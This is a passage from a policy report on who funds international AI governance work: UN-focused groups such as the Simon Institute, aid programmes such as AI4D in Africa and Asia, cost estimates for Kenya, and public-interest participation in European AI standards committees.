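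The money may have been more acceptable because it went to Longview, so the OECD was working with a partner organisation rather than taking a grant directly from a foundation with strong views about AI.

### The Simon Institute and its donors

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance is the clearest example of an outside group that philanthropy has paid to work on the UN. It started in Geneva in 2021 with a broad interest in global catastrophic risks. Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* describes one of its early reports as the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change. The institute also wrote a report with the UN's disaster risk office on hazards that can escalate.

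In 2023 it narrowed its work to AI. In 2024 it followed the negotiations and commented on successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, the agreement in which governments promised to create the panel and the Dialogue. In 2025 it recommended designs for the two bodies and ran workshops for negotiators. It has also given diplomats in Geneva a three-part briefing series on AI governance, taught courses in English and French for UN missions in New York, and shown them live demonstrations of AI systems.

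The GenAI Collective's event notice *Behind the Scenes of Global AI Diplomacy* adds that the institute supports the panel and arranges direct discussions with China. These descriptions probably come from the institute itself, and the negotiators would have produced some kind of panel without its help. But diplomats at a small mission often cover several subjects, so a clear, well-timed briefing could plausibly affect what they ask for.

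The Simon Institute's funding has been precarious. By July 2022 it had received $820,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and more than $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The Future Fund had supplied about two-thirds of this money, and FTX collapsed that November.

Open Philanthropy then became the institute's largest known donor, replacing another dominant donor. Its general support grant, apparently from 2024, provided about $730,000 a year for two years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave another $400,000 in 2025. If the institute spent the Fund's grant in a single year, Open Philanthropy provided about 65 per cent of the two donors' money that year.

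The institute may have had other income, which would make it less dependent on these three donors than it appears here. All three are catastrophic-risk funders, so if that community lost confidence in UN work, the institute could lose most of its known funding at once. Open Philanthropy's own argument about donors applies strongly here, because a group that advises diplomats from 193 countries would benefit from some supporters outside the United States.

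The sums are also small for the work involved. At an assumed $120,000 a year per person, Open Philanthropy's grant would pay for six people to cover two cities, two new institutions and any diplomats who wanted training. The Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab argues that AI diplomacy lacks the experienced practitioners, expert networks and regular informal contacts that nuclear, climate and trade diplomacy built up over decades. Six people could provide only some of this.

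### Smaller grants for research

Other funders have paid for research on how countries might cooperate. Open Philanthropy's grant to CIGI, the Canadian think tank, went to its Global AI Risks Initiative. Duncan Cass-Beggs runs the initiative, which promotes international cooperation on global AI risks, according to Open Philanthropy. The governments of Canada and Ontario and CIGI's founder, Jim Balsillie, have also supported CIGI, so the organisation as a whole depends less on one American donor than the Simon Institute does.

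The MacArthur Foundation, a public-interest technology funder in this field, chose the University of Cambridge. In 2023 it gave $500,000 over a little more than three years to set up a project on AI and geopolitics with a "rights-based approach", according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Cambridge In America*. In 2026 it added $600,000 over two years, which nearly doubled the annual support. The project now presents itself as an alternative to talk of an AI arms race. That brings it close to the concerns of catastrophic-risk funders, many of whom worry that competition between the United States and China will lead developers to cut corners on safety. (MacArthur's records place the grants in New York, where Cambridge has its American fundraising charity.)

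The smallest grant, 373,000 Swedish kronor (about $39,000), went from the Cooperative AI Foundation to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in 2025. It paid for a preliminary study of how interactions between AI agents could threaten international peace and security. SIPRI was to raise the subject with security diplomats and work out what a larger project should examine. This is a sensible use of a small grant because the UN's panel and Dialogue can't deal with military AI, so questions about how one country's agents might react to another's have to be addressed elsewhere.

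| Funder | Recipient | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Simon Institute, Longview's OECD project and CIGI | 2024 or not given | $2,531,270 |
| MacArthur Foundation | Cambridge project on AI and geopolitics | 2023 and 2026 | $1,100,000 |
| Future Fund | Simon Institute | By July 2022 | $820,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Simon Institute | By July 2022 | More than $380,000 |
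| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Simon Institute | 2025 | $400,000 |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | SIPRI | 2025 | About $39,000 |

The grants in the table total about $5.3 million, and more than half of that, about $3.1 million, went to one organisation, the Simon Institute. The table leaves out general support to American and British groups that do some international work, and other donors have surely made grants that belong in it.

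### A proposal for an interim institution

*Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024), published by CIGI, proposed spending far more. Under its plan, one or more donors would give tens of millions of dollars to start an international AI body immediately and hand it to the UN within about three years. David Evan Harris teaches at Berkeley and once worked at Meta, and Anamitra Deb ran the technology programme at Omidyar Network.

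Advocates of foundation funding argued that foundations could act faster than governments or the UN. UN officials had told them that a small team would grow into a full UN AI office by the end of 2025, which the advocates considered much too late. Governments also hesitate to regulate first, because a company can threaten to leave. A foundation can decide in weeks and doesn't need the consent of rival states.

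The institution would have employed 50 to 60 experts in one place. They would have helped any government that asked to draft AI laws, designed a model licensing system that countries could adopt, and tried to align the work of different standards bodies. They would also have recorded what failed, so that the UN could design a better successor.

If "tens of millions" meant $30 million over three years, a staff of 55 would cost about $180,000 per person per year, including travel and meetings, which is tight for senior technical experts but plausible. The $30 million total is only a little more than half of what Open Philanthropy gave to found CSET in Washington, so at least one funder could have afforded it.

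Harris and Deb estimated that American private foundations gave more than $300 million to AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, about a third of it for governance and policy. They called this a rough minimum, and it does look low, because Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET alone roughly equal the estimate for all governance and policy work.

Private funding for UN work had a precedent in 1997, when the United States was withholding more than $1 billion in UN dues. The media owner Ted Turner pledged $1 billion that year and created the United Nations Foundation to distribute it. In February 2026 the foundation brought ambassadors and experts together in New York to discuss how the new panel and Dialogue should work, according to its *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). Philanthropy also helped to pay for the UN advisory body of 2023–24, whose report recommended creating the panel. This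 may be the most successful private investment in the field, since a temporary group of 38 experts led to a permanent UN mechanism within two years.

The Gates Foundation's support for the World Health Organization is a more ambiguous precedent. The foundation gave $531 million in 2018–19, second only to the United States. The money let the organisation do much more, but it also led people to ask why global health depended so much on one man.

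An AI institution funded entirely by private donors would have faced that question from the start. Harris and Deb accepted that it would eventually need a democratic mandate, so they put "interim" in its name. But developing countries might well have objected to rules that experts had drafted with a billionaire's money before those countries' governments had a say. The UN panel has been criticized even though only one of its four donors is private, which suggests how strong the objections could have been.

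Governments soon acted on part of the idea. They adopted the Global Digital Compact in the month the paper appeared, and created the panel and the Dialogue less than a year later. Omidyar Network Fund, from the same philanthropic group that employed Deb, became one of the panel's first donors. Harris and Deb had proposed that private money come before the mandate, but the mandate came first, which is probably better for legitimacy. Much of their list remains undone. The panel can't draft a law for a ministry or design a licensing system, and it has three drafting staff, far fewer than 50 or 60 experts.

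### Is the work worth funding?

Sceptics can point out that none of these bodies has any power over the companies or countries that matter most. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. The American government opposed the panel, and the American representative told the UN that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Inquirer.

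Negotiators have argued over even modest commitments. One draft of the 2025 resolution mentioned a future General Assembly resolution on AI governance. Such a resolution would not normally bind anyone, but negotiators disputed the wording and settled on "common understandings", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A donor who shares Muehlhauser's doubts about global regulation could reasonably conclude that $1 million does more in Washington, where it might affect a law that OpenAI has to obey.

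Supporters reply that binding laws often use wording first written by bodies that can't enforce it. In 2023, the OECD defined an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Salvaggio (2026) notes in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the UN panel's report and the EU AI Act use almost the same phrase. In the Act, that wording helps decide which products the law covers and therefore who can be fined. A few experts in an OECD working group thus affected companies that the OECD has no power over.

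This is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of benefit. EU lawmakers would have found some definition anyway, and a shared one mainly saves companies and regulators from having to reconcile several. It says little about how strict the rules should be. (Salvaggio's criticism of the panel shows that people can also fight over such wording, because a description of AI as something that acts by itself may distract from the people who designed it.)

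The panel's facts may be more valuable than its definitions. Its brief on the Hugging Face breach appeared about two months after the event, whereas the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a cycle of reports. A foreign ministry with no AI specialists could read one short assessment from experts its own government helped appoint. But the panel depends on what others disclose. Tucker and colleagues noted that it criticises developers for assessing their own products but relies heavily on their evidence for its claims about capabilities. The panel can't get better evidence by demanding documents, as a regulator like the EU AI Office can.

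The strongest case is about representation. About 155 UN member states belong to neither the OECD, which has 38 members, nor the G7, which has seven. Some have joined the OECD's principles or attended AI summits, but for most the Dialogue is the only regular meeting on AI governance where they have a seat by right. Guterres said the panel would let all countries "engage on an equal footing" regardless of their technology (Euronews, 2026). Before the first Dialogue, he promised "every nation at the same table" (United Nations, 2026).

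He was too optimistic about equality. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and a delegate who can't follow the discussion has little influence. Briefings like the Simon Institute's can at least help diplomats already in Geneva and New York, but training governments in poorer countries is mostly a separate and larger job.

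How much this matters to a catastrophic-risk funder depends on whether the United States and China ever want an agreement. If they don't, the UN can do little about frontier AI. An agreement would require agreed terms, trusted facts and support from other countries, which take years to build. A funder who thought such an agreement had even a 10 per cent chance could justify spending a few million dollars preparing for it, given that CSET alone received more than $100 million.

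The next year is a good time to fund this work. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations (2026), and its co-chairs have to consult governments on the "common understandings" that replaced the disputed resolution. Later, at a review of the Global Digital Compact, the General Assembly may decide whether and how the panel and the Dialogue continue. Diplomats will want advice on both the consultations and the review. If Open Philanthropy's two-year grant to the Simon Institute began in 2024, it will have run out by then unless Coefficient Giving has renewed it.

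## Who paid for AI governance capacity in Africa, Asia and Latin America?

Aid agencies have paid for most of the AI governance work in these regions that has a published budget. The largest programme, AI for Development (AI4D), has £63.6 million from Britain and Canada, though perhaps half is for building and using AI rather than governing it. Catastrophic-risk funders have spent much less, mostly on introducing students to the field. Open Philanthropy's only published grant for AI policy work in these regions was $110,000 for the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales.

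### What a country needs

To govern AI, a government needs officials who can draft and enforce rules, local researchers who can test whether foreign models work safely in the country's own languages, and diplomats who know enough about AI to take part in international negotiations.

In 2024, 59 per cent of UN member states, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Even a country with a strategy may have no plan for carrying it out. UN Secretary-General Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never joined any discussion of AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

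Local testing matters because a model that is safe in English may not be safe in other languages. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarizes work by the UN's scientific panel, reports that users can get around a model's safeguards more easily in some languages with little training data. Native speakers can help build tests that find these weaknesses, but their work needs funding.

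### What this would cost in Kenya

Kenya is a good example because it has a national AI strategy, belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes and attracts several kinds of donor.

In Kenya, donors mostly fund people who advise government officials, while the state pays the officials themselves. AI4D supports a policy hub in Kenya that covers East Africa, and researchers with AI4D grants helped draft Kenya's AI strategy, according to *AI for Development* (2025), a review by Britain's foreign and aid ministry, FCDO. The American Ford Foundation's *Core support to the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law* (2025) lists a grant of $200,000 over three years to Strathmore University's technology law centre. That is about $67,000 a year, perhaps enough for one or two lawyers.

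The Ford Foundation's *Building Trust, Safety and Inclusion in Governance Amid Rapid Technological Change* (2025) is a much larger grant, of $3 million over two years, to the Institute of Public Finance Kenya. Counting it all as AI governance funding could overstate the total, because its listed topics are civic participation, international affairs and technology, and "governance" in its title probably means government in general. The Gates Foundation's *Qhala Trust* (2026) lists $50,000 for a Nairobi organisation to spend one month improving coordination on responsible AI across African countries. Its subjects included health, farming, education and climate, so only part of the grant can have been for work on rules.

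Kenya also has people who could learn to test models. With AI4D money, a team at the University of Embu built BESHTE, an HIV chatbot that works in English, Swahili and the slang Sheng. The same skills could help researchers check whether a foreign model gives dangerous advice in Sheng that it would refuse to give in English. But AI4D paid for BESHTE as a health tool, and testing someone else's model would be a separate project.

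Sending delegates abroad is the cheapest of the three needs, but travel alone doesn't prepare them to negotiate. AI Safety Asia, a nonprofit founded in 2024, asked donors for $60,000 to hold a 55-minute ministerial session at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The budget also covered two or three follow-up calls with governments and a short private memo. Half of the budget was for staff, according to the request.

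The table below gives rough cost estimates for all three needs. They are based on assumed staffing, salaries and other costs, and the real costs could easily be twice as high.

| Need | What the money would buy | Assumed cost per year | Who pays for related work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Five specialists at $40,000 each | $200,000 | Kenyan state, with advice paid for by AI4D and Ford |
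| Model testing | Four researchers at $40,000 each, plus $100,000 for computing and access to models | $260,000 | AI4D, mostly for building AI tools |
| Delegations | Ten trips at $6,000 each | $60,000 | Kenyan state and occasional donors |

The total for one country is $520,000 a year, less than the $700,000 that Founders Pledge spent on two sets of manipulation tests for the EU AI Office. At that rate, 50 countries would cost $26 million a year, a little under a fifth of what Coefficient Giving's governance team directed in 2025. It would probably be harder to find 250 officials and 200 researchers with the right skills than to raise the money.

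### Groups that work on advanced AI

ILINA, which is also in Kenya, trains young African researchers to work on catastrophic risk. Its junior fellowship combines a seminar with mentored research. *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a page on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, lists an approved grant to pay each fellow $12,000 and cover travel to conferences. The money goes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, as GovAI's 2020 grant did.

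Open Philanthropy had also given $294,000 to Cecil Abungu, who leads ILINA, for a fellowship across English-speaking Africa. It described the fellowship's subjects as effective altruism, a movement to find the most useful ways to do good, and longtermism, the view that people should give great weight to the distant future. AI risk is a major concern in both, but the grant was not for AI policy.

In Brazil, Open Philanthropy paid for Condor Camp, a residential summer programme where students discussed existential risk. Open Philanthropy reports giving $301,197 in June 2023, and Good Ventures' *Condor Camp* lists a further $652,465 later. Together with Abungu's funding, this comes to $1,247,662, more than eleven times the Observatorio's $110,000. The money came from Open Philanthropy's budget for building a community around catastrophic risks, so it doesn't change the estimate of $5.5 million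 for AI governance in the four arenas.

Condor Camp later took its programme to South Africa, where 24 people attended a week-long camp in November 2024. Six of them started AI safety groups at the universities of the Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. About two worked on evaluations for Britain's AI safety institute through a group in Cape Town, according to Manifund. Condor Camp has since closed, which may leave the new groups without their most obvious source of help. A larger community remains active in Buenos Aires, where the AI safety hub BAISH runs courses and a six-month scholarship. Its members do much of their research in short sprints because they have no permanent laboratory.

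Luminate, a donor concerned with democracy, gave AI Safety Asia a one-year grant of $110,000 in 2025 through the DotAsia Foundation, according to Luminate's *DotAsia Foundation* (2025). Luminate is a less typical funder for an organisation that works mainly on AI safety. It recorded the grant under "Information Ecosystems" and has also supported the European AI & Society Fund.

In India, the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, supports the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi in studying AI safety institutes in poorer countries. In South Africa, the University of Cape Town is to host an African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace, which will study AI's risks and try to get African views into international talks. The hub is part of AI4D, according to Engineering News' *UK backs new AI initiatives in Africa to promote safe, inclusive innovation*.

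AI4D also pays for a policy network across South and East Asia. IDRC's *Asia AI4D Observatory* lists almost C$3 million for the network over 36 months. That is more than any published grant by a catastrophic-risk funder for work in these regions.

| Recipient | Region | Funder | Amount | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia AI4D Observatory | South and East Asia | IDRC | CAD 2,998,300 | Three years |
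| Condor Camp (two grants) | Brazil | Open Philanthropy | $953,662 | Not given |
| Cecil Abungu | English-speaking Africa | Open Philanthropy | $294,000 | Not given |
| AI Safety Asia | Asia | Luminate | $110,000 | One year |
| Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales | Latin America and the EU | Open Philanthropy | $110,000 | Not given |
| ILINA | Kenya | Donors on Manifund | $12,000 per fellow, plus travel | Not given |

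### How much aid money is for governance?

AI4D began in 2020 as a five-year programme for Africa, with CAD 20 million from Sweden's aid agency and Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC). It supported three policy research hubs, three university laboratories and nearly 100 local AI projects, according to IDRC. Britain joined in 2024 and is supplying £53 million of the £63.6 million for the second phase, which runs to March 2029. By spring 2025 the programme had set up 12 laboratories in 11 African countries.

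The programme has since expanded in Asia, with another CAD 34.7 million from Britain and CAD 6.9 million from IDRC. IDRC now puts the total for the whole initiative at CAD 100 million. This seems to be largely the same money as the £63.6 million, so adding the two would count much of it twice.

The British review offers a rough way to separate governance from other work. Reviewers score the programme on six goals and give each a weight:

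| Goal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Helping researchers influence policy | 23% |
| Research on AI governance and AI's effects on society | 23% |
| Laboratories, networks and training | 23% |
| Developing AI tools | 18% |
| Datasets | 13% |
| Helping proven tools reach more people | 0% |

The top two rows cover governance and make up 46 per cent of the total weight. The weights reflect expected impact rather than spending, but if funding were divided in proportion to them, governance would get about £29 million (roughly $37 million) over five years. That is almost seven times Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million for all four arenas.

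This estimate is probably too high, because the research goal includes work that has little to do with rules. In the first year, AI4D researchers published two peer-reviewed articles under that goal, one about AI for farming in sub-Saharan Africa and the other about AI in South Asian health care. Counting only the goal of influencing policy would lower the estimate to about £14.6 million ($19 million), which is still more than three times Open Philanthropy's spending on the arenas.

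However, little of this money seems to go to work on frontier models. AI4D's researchers study subjects such as health regulation, gender and inclusion, and one of the publications for policymakers FCDO describes is a Latin American paper on why governments should regulate medical AI. These are sensible subjects for an aid agency, but a government that asked AI4D's hubs how to respond if a frontier model helped someone attack its power grid might not find a specialist. The new hub in Cape Town could help with such questions.

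Other aid money more clearly funds the use of AI. AI4D and the Gates Foundation are jointly investing £8 million in a hub for African languages to produce data for AI systems. At the 2025 G7, Canada announced CAD 1.5 million for computing power, on top of CAD 16 million for AI4D, according to IDRC. IDRC also reports that a group of funders including Google.org is putting more than CAD 5 million into finding out which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. The results should interest regulators too, since they could help governments avoid buying tools that don't work.

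Work on using AI and work on governing it sometimes overlap. Recordings used to train a model to understand Hausa could also help researchers test whether its safeguards work in Hausa. But a funder has to pay for that test separately, and a ministry under pressure to show results will usually find it easier to announce a new farming app than a safety test.

Aid can also disappear quickly. The aid agency USAID belonged to the same group of funders as AI4D and co-funded a computing project before the US government restructured the agency. Britain and Canada supply nearly all of AI4D's current budget, so a change in British government priorities could harm African AI policy research more than anything Coefficient Giving has done or failed to do.

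### The proposed UN fund

Guterres has proposed a far larger source of money, a voluntary Global Fund for AI. His July 2025 report to the General Assembly suggested starting with $1–3 billion to help the least prepared countries over two to four years. In February 2026 he told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the target was $3 billion and that this was less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News (2026).

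According to the report, existing schemes would miss many countries. African governments had resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund, but even if it reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing. The United Nations also warned that donors had announced several funds without saying clearly where the money would come from.

Guterres's own fund has the same problem. His report suggested that technology platforms could voluntarily give 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. It also described bonds that would turn donors' long-term pledges into immediate funding, and debt relief for countries that invest in AI. In July 2026 he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* in the Kenyan news outlet Eastleigh Voice. In late November he still described the fund as a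 proposal. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

If the fund does start, governance will probably get a small part of it. The UN's definition of minimum capacity covers skills, computing power, data, models, a national strategy and international cooperation. Only the last two are mainly about governance, and they are the cheapest. Giving 50 countries the $520,000 a year assumed for Kenya would cost $78 million over three years, about 8 per cent of the smallest version of the fund. The rest could go to computers and data without leaving governance short, but only if somebody stopped ministers from spending that 8 per cent on data centres.

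### Coefficient Giving's call on global health

The lower end of Coefficient Giving's call on global health and transformative AI is $10 million, about 90 times the Observatorio's grant, so it matters a lot whether the call counts as AI governance.

The call comes from the organisation's Global Health and Wellbeing division and was announced by Deena Mousa, a programme officer who helps choose the division's causes. Mousa said staff will judge proposals by their expected effect on health and economic prosperity. They are interested in outcomes that would break sharply with the past but not be catastrophic. A separate fund, Navigating Transformative AI, still covers catastrophes.

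Applicants could ask for less than $100,000 for a short study, up to $1 million to hire staff or start a small organisation, or up to $10 million for something larger. Coefficient Giving said it was especially keen to start new organisations and welcomed applicants based in poorer countries. It won't use the call to fund "AI for good" tools, such as an app that diagnoses crop disease, though it may support those through its ordinary grants. It is also unlikely to fund research with no plan to reach the public or policymakers.

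Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* gives 17 examples of projects the funder might support. One, listed among the grants of more than $1 million, is clearly AI governance. It would help regulators in poorer countries oversee AI-driven financial services, gig-work platforms and automated hiring. A policy fellow who might work inside a government could also qualify, because AI policy is one of the suggested subjects. Most of the others would help countries adapt to AI, including research on how governments can raise taxes if fewer people have jobs, and a project to track how AI affects workers in call centres and software outsourcing.

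AI governance is probably a fairly small part of Coefficient Giving's call. Even so, a single $1.5 million grant to help regulators would exceed everything Open Philanthropy is known to have spent on AI policy in these regions. Coefficient Giving warned applicants that larger grants would take longer to review.

The division of labour leaves a gap. An African ministry that wanted help supervising hiring software could make a good case to the global health staff. A group in Nairobi studying how African governments should respond to a loss of control over AI would have to apply to the AI governance team, which has shown much less interest in Africa. Such research isn't a priority for either team, though neither has rejected it.

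### Catastrophe or present harms?

People in these regions disagree about which AI risks deserve their limited money and attention, and many start with the systems already in use. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, argues that poorer countries can't simply copy existing AI safety institutes. It compares existing and planned institutes in 11 jurisdictions, including Britain, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. Its main concerns for the Global South are local problems such as bias and low digital literacy, and a shortage of money and expertise. It also raises the concern that richer countries are turning from safety towards innovation, which could leave newer institutes with fewer partners.

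Researchers at Brazil's Igarapé Institute warn that poorer countries may come to rely on AI systems that richer ones design and regulate, and that those systems carry foreign values. The institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) gives the history of flight as an example. Americans credit the Wright brothers with the first powered flight, while Brazilians celebrate Alberto Santos-Dumont, and a model trained mostly on Western text may present the American version as settled fact. The harm here is minor, but the same thing could happen with land disputes, religion or the record of a dictatorship.

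Other organisations in these regions prioritise catastrophic or fast-moving risks. ILINA wants more Africans to research existential risk from AI and believes they could have a large impact. AI Safety Asia emphasises incidents that spread across borders within hours, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure. It argues that Asian governments have few ways to coordinate a response, so a technical failure could turn into a diplomatic one. Misuse of frontier models can harm countries that don't build them, and those with weak cybersecurity may suffer more.

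Some young campaigners want to address AI safety and human rights together. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and colleagues, calls for AI safety institutes in the Global South, a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, human rights assessments and tests for cultural bias. Most of these campaigners come from countries such as India, Ghana, Nigeria, Bangladesh and Kenya. They fear that AI companies could move their riskiest practices to countries with weak rules, just as rich countries shipped toxic waste to places with weaker environmental laws in the 1980s and 1990s. The waste trade led to an international treaty, the Basel Convention.

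These priorities probably compete more for officials' time than for money. Catastrophic-risk donors are unlikely to pay for a lawsuit over biased facial recognition, so their grants to ILINA probably take little money away from rights groups. But if a ministry has only one AI specialist, working on loss of control leaves her less time for surveillance or for workers who label data for foreign companies. Even a small grant from a foreign donor with a strong preference could easily distort her agenda.

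The two sides could still agree on some practical measures. At a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the cut-off to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. A cut-off would appeal both to people who resent depending on American companies and to people who fear losing control of those companies' products. Testing models in local languages has similarly broad appeal, because it can reveal both bias and weak safeguards.

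### Do small grants go further?

A common argument for funding these regions is that so few people work on AI policy there that even a modest grant can affect a whole country. A capable analyst in Accra, for example, probably has a better chance of getting a minister's attention than one in Brussels. The Igarapé Institute's figures make this argument plausible. Of the 734 laws, strategies, recommendations and other AI policy instruments it counted from 2011 to 2024, 299 were in Europe and Central Asia, 45 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 26 in South Asia and only 15 in sub-Saharan Africa.

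AI4D has the best evidence of actual influence. According to FCDO, AI4D researchers helped draft national AI strategies in Senegal, Ghana, Nigeria, Kenya, Uganda and South Africa, as well as the African Union's continental strategy. In the first year of its second phase, AI4D reported that its evidence had informed 11 new policies or regulations. Its record is much broader than that of any catastrophic-risk funder in these regions. ILINA and Condor Camp mainly report where their alumni went next.

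It is still a donor's account of its own programme. "Informed" could mean that a researcher wrote a chapter or attended a single consultation. The programme plans to measure its effect on policy by whether countries improve their scores on the Global Index on Responsible AI, but it also counts the release of that index among its achievements. An outside evaluator who interviewed the officials behind two or three of the strategies would provide better evidence.

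The policies named in the review are also strategies and frameworks, which governments can ignore. Binding rules are rare everywhere. Only 24 of the 734 instruments the Igarapé Institute counted were laws or binding agreements. The institute found only three comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025, those of the EU, China and Peru. It judged that Peru's law focused more on economic growth than on safety.

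AI4D's record also doesn't show that small grants are enough. The head of the Responsible AI Lab at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology contributed to Ghana's national strategy, but besides AI4D's support, the lab had €1.03 million from the French embassy and separate British money for its policy work. Officials probably consulted its head because the lab was already well known, and such a reputation takes years to build.

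Training grants have a different weakness because successful graduates may leave. ILINA says it has helped Africans join leading AI governance organisations, and Condor Camp cites a research position at GovAI in Britain as an example of its alumni's success, according to Manifund. A Brazilian researcher may well have more influence on frontier AI from London than from Brasília. The grant could therefore be a good way to reduce catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give a Brazilian ministry an expert to consult.

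Podar and colleagues suggest three reasons why poorer countries miss AI safety summits: the hosts don't invite them, they lack the capacity to contribute, or the agenda leaves out their concerns. Foundations can help only with capacity, because the hosts control the guest list and the agenda.

The best use of a small grant is probably to add frontier AI expertise to an institution that governments already trust. AI4D's three policy hubs, in Senegal, Kenya and South Africa, already advise governments. Hiring one frontier AI specialist for each, at an assumed $60,000 a year, would cost $180,000 a year, only $70,000 more than the Observatorio's grant.

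## Who paid for a public-interest voice in technical standards?

The EU gives about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment when experts write technical standards. That money covers standards for every kind of product, so only part of it pays for work on AI. Foundations have added little. Open Philanthropy's published grants for AI standards total about $1.7 million, and 88 per cent of that went to two organisations in Berkeley, California. None of the grant descriptions mentions paying for someone to sit on a European standards committee.

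### How a standard is made

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or keeping records. Two committees matter most for AI. The first is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. It had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The second is JTC 21, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021.

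At ISO and IEC, a national standards body usually proposes a new standard and the other members vote on whether to start work. For the AI Act, the European Commission made the proposal in May 2023, when it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.

JTC 21 has five working groups, where experts try to agree on a text. They speak for themselves or their employers, not for their countries. Whoever brings the first draft has a lot of influence. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant, said work often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on the subject can offer it, and the others then argue over its wording. His account appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign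 group that opposes corporate lobbying.

Each country's national standards body, such as Germany's DIN or France's AFNOR, has a "mirror committee" that follows the European work and decides the country's position. When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open it to public comment. The national bodies then vote formally on the draft, and if it passes, CEN and CENELEC ratify and publish it.

A published standard has no special legal effect until the European Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks the standard against the Act and cites it only if satisfied, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to comply with the law. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

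The two committees' work is closely connected because CEN and CENELEC have agreed to give international standards priority where they meet European needs. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones, according to Corporate Europe Observatory.

### What the details decide

The AI Act requires the risk remaining in a high-risk system to be "acceptable" and its data to be representative, but it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or how representative the data must be. JTC 21's standards are supposed to make such requirements usable. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so an engineer working through a standard may be the only person who checks a hiring tool before it goes on sale.

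Standards also tend to prescribe a process instead of a result. Shrishak gave the example of a standard with a fixed number of steps for finding and reducing bias in data. A company could complete every step, and its product could still discriminate.

American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work, for the Act's rules on quality management. But "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001 means risk to the organisation, whereas in the Act it means risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both the ISO committee and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

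The European Commission eventually ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to decide what to keep. According to the same expert, nobody had challenged the definition at SC 42. A few more public-interest experts there might have raised the problem years earlier, before companies had based their procedures on the international text.

### What one expert costs

Employers usually pay the salaries, travel and hotels of the experts who work on technical standards, and often a membership fee to a national standards body. The fee isn't always the main obstacle. France, for example, lets most independent companies with fewer than 250 employees take part without paying.

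Taking part in standards-setting requires time that is hard to find. Natalia Giorgi, who works on standards for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), said that collecting her members' feedback while taking part in meetings is a full-time job. Another nonprofit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to documents. A charity with a one-year grant that faced the same delay would have three months left to influence the standards.

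Nobody seems to have published the cost of one AI standards expert, so the estimate below rests on assumptions. It uses the salary assumed earlier for a policy specialist in a national capital.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and employer's costs | One full-time specialist | €80,000 |
| Travel | Eight meetings at €1,250 each | €10,000 |
| Membership | One national standards body | €3,000 |
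| Overheads | Office, software and administration | €7,000 |
| Total | | €100,000 |

Salary is four-fifths of the total cost, so even tripling the membership fee would make little difference. A charity could save money by sending someone part-time, but that person would have to compete with representatives of large companies, who often work in teams.

One expert for each of JTC 21's five working groups would cost €500,000 a year. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that taking part at ISO and IEC as well would take twice the resources. That suggests a total of about €1 million a year, less than 1 per cent of what Coefficient Giving's governance team directed in 2025.

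### Who sits on the committees?

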